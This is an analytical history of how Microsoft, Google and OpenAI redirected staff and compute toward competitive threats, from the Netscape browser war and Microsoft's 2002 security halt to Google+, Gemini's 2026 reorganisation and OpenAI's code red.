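Netscape, a start-up, released a web browser called Navigator in December 1994, and within months it was by far the most used. On May 26, 1995, Gates sent his executives a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints. He assigned the internet "the highest level of importance" and estimated Navigator's share of browser use at 70%. He added that he had seen almost no Microsoft file formats in ten hours of browsing.

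Gates worried mainly about Windows, not the browser. Programs get many basic functions from the operating system through application programming interfaces, or APIs. A program written for Windows's APIs would not run on another system until its developer adapted it, which took time and money. Most developers therefore wrote for Windows, which had the most users, and most users chose Windows because it had the most programs. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge who later tried the government's case against Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, called this the "applications barrier to entry" in his *Findings of Fact* of November 1999.

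Navigator ran on several operating systems and offered developers its own APIs. If enough developers used those instead of the Windows APIs, their programs would run wherever Navigator did, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Gates wrote that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". Sun Microsystems had a similar aim for its programming language Java, and in May 1995 Netscape agreed to ship Java with every copy of Navigator. The threat was still distant. Jackson noted that Navigator and Java together offered fewer than a thousand APIs, while Windows 98 offered nearly ten thousand.

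Gates later said that Microsoft decided to build browsing into Windows at an executive retreat on April 5, 1994, before Navigator existed. If so, Microsoft could not have combined the browser with Windows just to hurt Netscape. The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* (1998) contrasted his claim with trial exhibits from May 1995, in which a Microsoft employee, Ben Slivka, described the company's internet development as chaotic. Jackson found that as late as autumn 1994, Microsoft planned to include low-level networking code in Windows 95 but no browser. The documents suggest that Microsoft had some early interest in the web but pursued it seriously only after Navigator succeeded.

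### What Gates redirected

Gates kept Microsoft's other products but asked for every product plan to "go overboard on Internet features." The server group had to match Netscape's products, including their billing and security features. Office had to let people publish documents over the internet. The online service MSN might have to become almost free, because so much of its content would soon be available elsewhere. The consumer software group was to leave any category where it could not be first or second. Paul Maritz, who ran the group responsible for Windows, was to make Windows machines the best choice for the internet.

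Gates wanted Microsoft to concentrate on its browser. Microsoft had at least seven programs that could display linked documents, and he warned that unless it unified them, the company would lose to Netscape and Sun. He also wanted to move the browser from a separately sold add-on pack into Windows 95, and he made it a major goal for PC makers to preinstall the browser.

Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, had five or six developers in early 1995 and more than a thousand in 1999. Microsoft spent over $100 million a year developing it and about $30 million a year marketing it. The first version, released in July 1995, was clearly worse than Netscape's Navigator. Reviewers praised version 3.0 in 1996, and after version 4.0 came out in late 1997, they were about evenly split between it and Navigator. Although Microsoft had far more money than Netscape, it took more than a year to come close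 to Navigator's quality and over two years to match it.

Microsoft's internet push hurt some of its other products. The company gave up the revenue it had planned to earn from selling the browser. It put America Online (AOL), the main competitor of its own MSN service, on the Windows desktop because AOL agreed to promote Internet Explorer. In January 1997 Maritz decided to hold back Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4.0 was ready, even if that meant missing the Christmas season. He accepted that the delay would harm PC makers, who were waiting for Windows 98's support for new hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted a message in which he had called browser share "job # 1".

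### The contracts

Microsoft competed with Netscape both by improving its own browser and by using its control of Windows. In June 1995 its representatives offered Netscape a "special relationship" if it would stop building a rival platform on Windows 95. After Netscape declined, Microsoft waited until late October to provide a technical interface that Netscape needed, so Navigator's Windows 95 version missed most of the holiday season.

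Microsoft also forbade PC makers to remove Internet Explorer from Windows. The makers handled customers' support calls, so many did not want to pay to support a second browser. Microsoft gave internet access providers a prominent place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer and largely stopped distributing Navigator. Fourteen of the fifteen largest providers in North America accepted such restrictions.

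AOL's terms were among the strictest. It could give no more than 15% of its subscribers another browser, and only if they asked for one. Microsoft also paid AOL $500,000, plus 25 cents for each existing subscriber who moved to software containing Internet Explorer, up to $1 million. It promised another $600,000 if 5.25 million subscribers had moved by April 1997. The share of AOL subscribers with that software rose from 34% to 92% in the year to January 1998.

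### How much the contracts mattered

By Microsoft's estimates, Navigator's share of browser use fell from over 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By late summer 1998 each had around half. Richard Schmalensee, Microsoft's economist at the trial, presented a survey in which Navigator's share held steady through 1997 and Internet Explorer gained from smaller browsers. Jackson gave it no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft had used different figures in its own planning.

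The best evidence on causes comes from comparing internet providers. AdKnowledge, an advertising company, recorded which browser loaded its advertisements and, when it could, which provider the user connected through. Jackson used these records to compare subscribers to providers under different restrictions.

| Subscribers of | Internet Explorer's share, January 1997 | August 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
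| Providers with no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% | 10 points |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | 27 points |
| AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe | 22% | 87% | 65 points |

If providers with no restrictions show what would have happened everywhere without the contracts, the contracts account for 17 of the 27 points, or a little over 60%. The other 10 would come from the browser being improved, free and included in Windows.

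That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Providers chose whether to sign, and those that did not may have had customers who already preferred Navigator. Jackson also thought AOL's subscribers were perhaps less technically skilled than others, and so less likely to replace the browser they were given. Either possibility would make the contracts' effect look larger than it was. But people who used unrestricted providers also bought PCs from makers that could not remove Internet Explorer, so part of their 10 points also came from a restriction.

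The timing suggests Internet Explorer had to be about as good as Navigator but did not have to be better. Its gains sped up after version 3.0, months before version 4.0 won many reviews. Jackson thought these gains would probably not have happened without the improvement in quality, and would have been much smaller without the restrictions. Microsoft's executives had expected something similar. In December 1996 one of them, James Allchin, asked who would win if the two browsers were equally good, answered that it would be the one with 80% of the market, and concluded that Microsoft had to use Windows. The refocusing gave Microsoft a browser that most people found acceptable, but its control of distribution probably did more to determine which browser they used.

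Netscape had to make Navigator free too and lost a significant part of its revenue, while Microsoft could fund Internet Explorer with its Windows profits. Navigator's users in the United States still increased from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998, because the number of people online was growing so fast. But developers cared about which browser would become the standard. In November 1998 Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL for $4.3 billion in shares. AOL kept Internet Explorer as its main browser to keep its own place on the Windows desktop.

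### United States v. Microsoft

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Jackson ruled against the company on most counts and in June 2000 ordered it split into an operating systems business and an applications business. Microsoft appealed.

The appeals judges drew much the same line between building a product and excluding a rival. *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2001) upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly in operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors, where Windows had over 95% of the market. The judges held that Microsoft could legally develop an attractive browser, give it away and even pay internet access providers to take it. But Microsoft broke the law by signing exclusive contracts with those providers and by mixing browser code into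 Windows files so that nobody could remove the browser without damaging Windows.

The judges reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that new competitors would find it hard to enter one. They sent the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows back to a lower court, which was to weigh the benefits of the tying against its harms. They also cancelled the order to break up Microsoft, because Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies and had given journalists secret interviews while the case was pending.

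The ruling does not establish that Navigator would have loosened Microsoft's hold on PCs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked only whether shutting out young competitors was the kind of conduct that could help a monopolist keep its power, and whether Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time. The judges called this test "rather edentulous" (toothless), but reasoned that a stricter one would reward a monopolist for acting early, before anyone could prove what its competitor might have become. Jackson had found too little evidence that, without Microsoft's actions, the two products would already have brought real competition to operating systems.

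The Justice Department settled with Microsoft in November 2001, and a new judge approved the terms, with some changes, a year later. Microsoft was not broken up, but it had to give software developers more information about Windows's interfaces and stop punishing PC makers that shipped rivals' software. By then Netscape was no longer an independent company. The appeals judges had remarked that six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The trial gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of one company's decisions, but only after those decisions had taken effect.

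Jackson found that the contest improved browsers and made them free, but that it also deprived consumers of choices and discouraged investment in anything that might threaten Microsoft. Petri argued in 2015 that a decade of antitrust cases had held the company back and helped Google and Apple to rise. This is hard to test, because Microsoft might have missed search engines and smartphones anyway. By 2015, though, Microsoft had lost its lead in browsers to its rivals.

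### How Windows became a target

Gates's 1995 memo mentioned security briefly in a long list of new features. He wrote that Microsoft's security plans "need to be strengthened" and that letting web pages download code to a PC would need safeguards to keep it from becoming a "virus hole". According to Jackson, mixing browser code into Windows more than users needed made it easier for viruses that came in through Internet Explorer to infect the rest of the system.

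In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, which are self-copying programs, spread across the internet. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software, and Nimda spread partly through flaws in Internet Explorer. Both products had been priorities since 1995, so the turn to the internet probably helped create the problem that the 2002 turn to security was meant to fix. A serious flaw in Windows XP then came to light within months of its release that year. Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft vice president, recalled in Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) that so many customers telephoned that the company bused in engineers, many from the team working on the next version of Windows, to take calls. Security problems were therefore delaying new features even before Microsoft decided to stop work on them.

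Customers had been complaining for some time. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quoted Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who was surprised that Microsoft was only now "hearing" them. Kusnetzky said that Microsoft had been patching individual programs rather than rethinking the basic design that let attackers in.

Microsoft had tried smaller measures first. By 2000, a central team called the Secure Windows Initiative was advising product groups and training their staff. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes it as essentially a consulting team for many products. Consultants can advise a group that is racing to ship a product, but they usually cannot stop the release. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) reports that the new initiative was the third on security in a year and had a better chance than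 the others, partly because it came from Microsoft's top executive.

### The halt of 2002

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, spent two hours explaining software flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had written with David LeBlanc. Gates read it over the weekend, Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). Another executive, Craig Mundie, had been urging the company to concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. On January 15, 2002 Gates, by then chairman and chief software architect, sent all full-time employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". In the copy that The Register published, he began by recalling his earlier memos on the company's highest priority, including those on the internet. Gates told employees to put security first when adding a feature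 conflicted with fixing a security problem.

The method came from the smaller team building the .NET Framework, a set of tools for programmers. That team had decided to do only security reviews and tests until its product was good enough to ship. Steve Lipner, who ran Microsoft's response to security flaws, said in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* (Infosecurity Magazine) that his colleagues proposed doing the same for the next server version of Windows. He said it was an enormous project, "but we couldn't think of anything better".

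Lipner told CODE Magazine that in the last week of January about four people trained all 8,500 staff who contributed to Windows, in repeated sessions in a conference room for some 950 people. From February 1 they all stopped other work. They began with *threat models*, lists of the ways an attacker might misuse each part of the system, and then reviewed and tested the code. A database recorded which developer had signed off on each file in Windows, so every file had a named person responsible for it.

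Microsoft originally planned to stop writing new code for February, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002), an independent research firm. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that Gates told customers the halt had lasted two months and had cost more than $100 million by July. That was about what Microsoft spent developing Internet Explorer in a year. The halt occupied 8,500 people for two months, or about 1,400 person-years of work. The cost comes to roughly $6,000 per person per month, so it probably covers little more than pay and leaves out sales lost to delay.

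The product, renamed Windows Server 2003, went on sale in April 2003. The halt directly caused two months of the delay. Fixing the flaws that engineers found, and testing the fixes, presumably added more time, but the public record does not separate this from the ordinary delays of a large software project.

Stopping the whole Windows division at once probably made the halt easier to keep. If only one team had stopped, its features would have fallen behind other teams', giving its managers a reason to cut the security work short. The halt applied to all teams equally, like the common rule for rival developers in Gan's model, and one executive could impose it.

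### The procedure and its results

Because a company cannot hold a two-month halt for every product, Microsoft turned the methods of 2002 into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which builds security work into each stage of development. Teams train their staff, model threats during design, use approved tools while coding, test by attacking their own product and pass a final security review before release. Lipner and Howard (2023), in *Inside the Windows Security Push*, trace the SDL directly to the 2002 halt. The SDL made security a requirement for release rather than an occasional campaign, and this may well be the halt's most lasting effect.

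The published results are favourable, but they are weak evidence. Critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products fell in 2011 to their lowest number in five years, according to an InformationWeek article reposted by NT Compatible. But all five years came after the halt, so the comparison cannot show what the halt achieved. The drop could equally reflect later improvements to the SDL, newer hardware protections or an unusually bad first year.

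Counts of known vulnerabilities also depend on how hard people look for them. Suppose a product contains 100 flaws and researchers find 10% of them in a year, so 10 become public. If its successor has only 50 flaws but researchers search three times as effectively, 15 become public, and the safer product looks worse. A product can also look safer than it is if researchers lose interest in it or secretly sell what they find. A company that rates the severity of its own flaws, as Microsoft does, can change the count of critical ones by rating them differently.

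*Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), published on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, a week after the memo, pointed out that progress towards trustworthy software is much harder to measure than performance or a list of features. Individual failures can be informative even when totals are not. A critic at CERIAS, a computer security research centre at Purdue University, accepted that the $100 million had improved Microsoft's code but listed serious flaws in Windows Vista, a version written entirely under the new procedure. One closely resembled a flaw that Microsoft had known about for years. Another was a buffer overflow, a long-understood programming mistake in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold.

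The SDL also suited boxed products released every three years. Microsoft acknowledged in *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that procedures built for such products were no longer sufficient, because it now tested changes on live services and faced attacks by governments.

### Why Microsoft could afford to stop

Windows had over 95% of the market for PC operating systems, and its customers could not easily leave because their programs would not run elsewhere, so few would have switched over a two-month delay. Microsoft's position was close to that of the lone developer in Gan's model, which can wait because it has no rival to beat. Microsoft had kept that position partly by methods that the appeals court had ruled illegal seven months before the memo. OpenAI, by contrast, had close rivals when it halted work for security reasons in 2026.

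Microsoft's dominance in PCs only partly explains the halt, because the product it held back was for servers. Gates had conceded in 1995 that the default internet server ran Unix, a competing family of systems, and Jackson treated server systems as separate from the PC market. Server customers had alternatives, and many had just spent weeks cleaning up after Code Red and Nimda. A safer product that shipped late might have sold better to them than one that shipped on time with the same flaws. Pressure from these customers probably made the halt worthwhile, and Microsoft could afford it because of its PC profits.

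The length of the product cycle also mattered. A two-month pause takes up less than 6% of a three-year cycle. A frontier developer that releases a model every four months would lose half a cycle to the same pause, and a competitor could release a model during it.

Microsoft also had repeated, unmistakable warnings. Worms spread in public, customers knew whose software had failed, and their calls tied up the company's engineers. Most of the race models don't include a series of smaller failures like these, which would make stopping a better choice than continuing.

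## Google's refocusings: Google+, Gemini and the 2026 reorganisation

In 2011 Google focused much of the company on competing with one rival, Facebook, as Microsoft had done with Netscape in 1995. The resulting social network, Google+, failed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google concentrated on a family of language models named Gemini, which took about three years to pass its rivals and then led only briefly. Google reorganised again in 2026 to catch up. Google's own statements document the end of Google+ fairly well, but much of what outsiders know about the 2026 reorganisation comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

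### A social network to answer Facebook

Google's previous attempt at social networking, Buzz, angered many people by automatically adding Gmail users' e-mail contacts to their networks. Google changed the service and in March 2011 settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over Buzz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google attempts to take on Facebook with new social networking service Google+* (2011). Fortune China (2011) reported that Google also had to revise its privacy policies and accept 20 years of government monitoring.

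Google's experience with its Buzz social network convinced some of its best-known engineers that the company was in danger. Facebook knew who people's friends were, and the engineers feared that a web organised around friendships would marginalise Google. Vic Gundotra led a project codenamed Emerald Sea to build a rival to Facebook and rework Google's existing products around social features. The threat was still distant, as Netscape's threat to Windows had been. The Los Angeles Times thought it unclear whether Facebook's gains were hurting Google yet.

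Larry Page, one of Google's founders, became chief executive in April 2011. Within days he told staff that their bonuses would depend on the company's "strategy to integrate relationships, sharing and identity across our products", according to a leaked memo that CIO's *Google CEO Page hones in on social networking* (2011) quotes. Bonuses could rise or fall by up to 25% depending on the strategy's success, whatever an employee worked on. The memo predated Google+ and covered the whole social strategy, so it didn't strictly tie pay to one product. But it rewarded people for helping with the chosen goal and gave them little reason to ask whether the goal was right.

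Google+ opened to a limited group in June 2011. Gundotra said it had taken far more people than any earlier Google project. Two unnamed sources cited in *Google+ Is Walking Dead* (Tsotsis and Panzarino, 2014) put its core group at 1,000 to 1,200 people by 2014. That is about as many as Microsoft had working on Internet Explorer in 1999.

Danny Crichton, an intern on Emerald Sea in 2011, later wrote that he tried Google+ for about ten minutes, went to find some food and did not open it again that day, SmartCompany reports. In Business Insider's *Why Google+ failed, according to Google insiders*, unnamed insiders partly blame the need to sort contacts into groups called circles, which took more thought than adding a friend on Facebook. They also blame high-resolution photos that loaded slowly on phones, just as Facebook was moving its business to phones.

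Microsoft won with a browser about as good as Netscape's because people used the one that came with their PC. Google had a similar advantage with Google+, since hundreds of millions of people already used its search and e-mail. But a social network, unlike a browser, is of little use until a person's friends join, and those friends were already on Facebook. Adding engineers could improve Google+ without solving that problem.

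Google began moving the team to other work in 2014, mainly on Android, its phone operating system, according to the same two sources. Marco Arment, a software developer who linked to the report on his blog, expected Google+ to look in hindsight like one of Google's worst strategic moves because it had harmed staffing, morale and the quality of other products, though nobody has measured that harm.

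### Exposed profiles

In October 2018 Google announced that it would close the consumer version of Google+. In *Project Strobe*, Smith (2018), a Google vice president of engineering, gave low use as one reason, reporting that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. Smith also disclosed a flaw that Google had found in March while reviewing outside developers' access to its users' data.

Google+ users could let an app read their own profile and the public parts of their friends' profiles. A flaw also let these apps read details that friends had shared with the user but not made public, such as an e-mail address, occupation or age. Google estimated that the flaw had affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 apps might have used the faulty interface.

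Both numbers cover only two weeks, because Google kept the relevant records no longer than that. The flaw had existed since 2015, according to *Google is Shutting Google+ Down Even Sooner After a New Leak* (Price, 2018), so the records covered less than 2% of the period and the total number of affected accounts could be much larger. For the same reason, Google's statement that it found no evidence of misuse is weak reassurance.

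Google did not tell users for seven months. Its privacy office considered what kind of data was involved, whether Google could tell which users to inform, whether anyone had misused the data, and whether users or developers could do anything in response, and decided that none of these justified a notice. Google could not tell which users to inform partly because it deleted the relevant records after two weeks. The Guardian (2018) noted that Google found the flaw while Facebook was under worldwide scrutiny over a very similar exposure, in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about users' friends.

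A month after announcing the closure of Google+, Google introduced a second flaw in a software update, affecting 52.5 million users. According to *Expediting changes to Google+* (Thacker, 2018), Google's routine tests caught the flaw and engineers fixed it within a week. Google disclosed it in December and brought the closure forward. After the public criticism in October, Google seems to have checked the product more carefully and reported problems sooner.

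The first flaw appeared at least several months after Google began moving staff away from Google+. It is therefore better evidence about a project that has fallen out of favour than about one that is still a priority. A company can reassign a product's engineers in weeks, but the product still holds its users' data, and someone has to watch it. Google was seven years into the 20 years of outside monitoring that regulators had imposed after Buzz, but this did not prevent the delay.

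### Chips spread across many teams

Google's next problem was almost the opposite. Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, was talking that year about models with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. Yet OpenAI, not Google, built GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much language models gained from scale.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI, then spent about a year running Google's work on large language models and helping to lead Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California. In Latent Space's 2024 interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he blamed the failure on the way Google divided its chips. Under what Luan called the Brain Credit Marketplace, each researcher received credits to buy chip time at a price that depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues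 not to run theirs.

Suppose 20 researchers hold equal credits for 2,000 chips. Each can use 100 chips at any time, which is plenty for testing an idea. A training run that needs 1,000 chips takes the credits of ten people, nine of whom must give up their own work for someone else's paper. No one in the system could decide to give one idea half of the chips. Luan thought that Google should have given Shazeer half of its chips, and that OpenAI would then have lost.

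Nelson argued for running cheap early trials in parallel and later choosing among them. Brain's marketplace suited the trials but made the choice very hard. Luan similarly described a research leader's job as moving resources towards ideas that are working and closing down some of the others, and said Google was not in the habit of doing this when he was there.

Luan had a stake in this explanation. He had worked at OpenAI, and in 2024 he was running Adept, a start-up that concentrated on one kind of AI product. If OpenAI's bet on scale had failed, the same facts would have made Google's caution look wise. Spreading chips across many projects also cannot fully explain what followed. By the spring of 2022 Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI still released the first hugely popular chatbot that November.

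### The code red and the merger

Google's management declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would hurt the search business, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot that answered questions directly might replace many of those searches without earning as much. Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned from retirement to help.

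In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, ran the combined Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, a long-time leader of Brain, and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind became the first technical leaders of Gemini, the model family that replaced the two laboratories' separate language models. The merger put most of Google's AI researchers under one head. This increased concentration within Google but did not change the number of competing companies.

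The merger also ended an arrangement in which each laboratory could expose the other's mistakes. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed another DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same amount of compute, because Chinchilla was trained on far more text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Brain's PaLM, published within days of Chinchilla, still followed the older approach. A single team might also have discovered this, but having two teams with different habits made it more likely.

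Google did not say publicly which projects the merger stopped. But Hassabis's laboratory pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals while it built Gemini, according to *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that some staff under Gemini's technical leaders still had unusual freedom in 2026 to do research unrelated to training the model. The merger therefore seems to have ended duplicate work on language models more than it narrowed research as a whole.

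Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. By June 2025 it had come from behind to lead on some important benchmarks (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). Gemini 3 outperformed every rival that November, and OpenAI responded by declaring a code red. Google took the lead three years after its own code red, whereas Microsoft matched Netscape's browser in about two.

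Nobody can say how much of this recovery came from the merger. Google also designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and funds research from its search profits, so it might have caught up even if it had kept two separate laboratories. The merger probably helped with the problem Luan described, because one programme could now get enough chips for the largest training runs.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the neglect of coding

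Google soon lost its lead to better models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Two people told Reuters that internal tests had shown the model behind rivals in coding and other areas. Google released three smaller models in the meantime. The strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers on an index of overall ability from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company.

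Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritise coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, other developers were improving models that could write software and carry out long tasks on their own. A Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in these areas and said its teams were working on it.

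Coding turned out to matter beyond programming. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write software. Coding agents also do a growing share of the work at AI companies, so a company with a weak agent probably improves its next model more slowly.

Google's 2022 code red partly explains this. Google declared it in response to a chatbot that threatened search, and a company that measures itself by search traffic and chat users will naturally work on chat. Gemini 3 then took first place, which must have made the choice look sound. The engineer who dated the mistake to 2025 said that by the time a company notices such a mistake, "a number of months have passed". Google+ staff had likewise worked hard on their assigned goal while the more important change, the move to phones, happened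 elsewhere.

Two Reuters sources gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that coding got too few chips because Google was short of them and because Gemini's many project leaders disagreed about how to use them. The engineers' account was that Google concentrated on the wrong target, whereas the Reuters account implies that it never fully concentrated and that coding lost the competition for chips, much as large models had in Brain's marketplace. Both accounts could be true, since managers who cared more about coding could have settled the disagreements in its favour. Google declined to comment to Reuters on these claims, though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that it would keep expanding its chip supply.

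The mistake was less dangerous for Google than it would have been for a smaller company. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products. Google lost years of work on Google+ and remained one of the world's richest companies. A developer that depends on one model may not get a second chance if it builds that model for the wrong purpose.

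### Departures and the August reorganisation

In one week of June 2026, Shazeer, by then a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. In early August Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Vinyals resigned to start a company together.

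Shazeer and the AlphaFold researchers took their experience to two of Google's strongest rivals, whereas Dean and Vinyals's company may add a competitor. Anonymous employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a great deal of money and engineers wanted shares in companies not yet listed on the stock market. They also said that staff were frustrated at being behind and worn out from trying to catch up. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google replied that staff regularly move between technology companies and that it was still attracting people who shared DeepMind's mission.

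On August 5 Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind and become its chairman. Nobody took over his title of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs its daily operations from Google's headquarters in Mountain View and reports to Pichai. Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. The next day, staff learned that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to the parent company, two unnamed sources said.

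The change was smaller than it looked from outside. Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, to put its models into products faster. Five sources told Reuters that he had been overseeing model development for more than a year. If they are right, he was already in charge of Gemini when, according to the engineers, the project neglected coding. Brin had also spent months pressing for more concentration. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April, he urged DeepMind to move faster, and two people said he had told key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

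Three anonymous engineers told Nolan that the reorganisation meant Google was absorbing DeepMind and power was moving from London to Mountain View. One said Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google's spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. But Google had no immediate plans to announce for the teams that had done research outside Gemini under the leaders who left.

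That research matters for safety as well as for variety. Reuters described the independence of these teams as a protection against commercial interests, and some staff feared that it would weaken. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, had already resigned in June over an April agreement that let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. He had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to win Dean's support. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, but Google kept the agreement. Turner's case concerns how customers use a model more than how fast Google builds it, but a merged laboratory whose head reports directly to Pichai gives staff with such objections fewer independent leaders to appeal to.

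### Gemini 4

Google had begun training Gemini 4 before the August announcement. It gave the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and released it generally on October 13. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Later that month Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth model of the family in about seven weeks, to replace Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro (The Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*). Because Neon replaced 3.1 Pro and not the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, 3.5 Pro probably never became Google's standard model.

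Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranks third on the Artificial Analysis index of overall ability and first on the same company's coding-agent index, with a score of 58.6. In August, Google's models had been far behind rivals on coding-agent tests. The announcement highlights tests on which Neon did well, and some of its other claims look weaker in outside assessments. Google says Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at its default setting, while Artificial Analysis puts the saving at about 17% and calls the improvement over Carbon small.

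Google went from well behind to first on a coding index in less than four months, which supports the engineers' view that it could do coding well but had not given it enough attention. The recovery is weaker evidence that the new management was effective, because Gemini 4 was already in training when Hassabis stepped aside, and engineers were by then describing coding as a major focus. The decisions behind the recovery therefore probably date from the spring or early summer, around the time of Brin's appeal to staff.

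The recovery has also made Google's models harder for outsiders to assess. Argon was generally available for only about five weeks before Neon replaced it, so an evaluator who spent a month testing it would have published results on a model Google was about to retire. Google reports that Neon passed 99.2% of its tests of honesty in agents, but Google wrote and ran those tests itself.

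## OpenAI's turn to ChatGPT and coding, December 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI refocused twice in less than four months. In December 2025 it moved people onto ChatGPT because Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its models. In March 2026 it turned to coding tools and business customers, where Anthropic was ahead, and by November it had closed or absorbed its separate video, science and robotics projects. OpenAI confirmed most of these decisions, but much of the public information about its reasons comes from leaked memos, unnamed staff and former employees who left after losing internal disputes.

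### The code red

Altman sent his "code red" memo on December 1, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). A week earlier he had warned staff to expect "rough vibes". ChatGPT still had far more users, with 800 million a week against Gemini's 650 million a month. The gap was wider than those numbers suggest, because Gemini's monthly total includes people who used it only once.

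OpenAI grades internal emergencies yellow, orange and red, and it had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Altman now wanted a "surge", according to a person who knew of the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), but he did not say exactly which fixes should come first. Invezz (2025) reported that he set up daily calls among the teams responsible for ChatGPT and encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily. He postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

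Altman also promised a new reasoning model within a week and told staff that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. That model must have been almost finished, so the surge can't have produced it. Staff reassigned for a few weeks can make a chatbot faster or more reliable, but a new model takes months. The code red therefore probably moved product staff more than research compute.

OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. By March it was testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. It was losing money and hoped to raise another $100 billion, so it had strong reasons to start earning revenue from advertising soon.

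### Refused requests for compute

OpenAI had begun to narrow its research before the memo. In February 2026 The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that over several months executives had often refused computing credits to researchers outside the language-model teams, or granted too little for them to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

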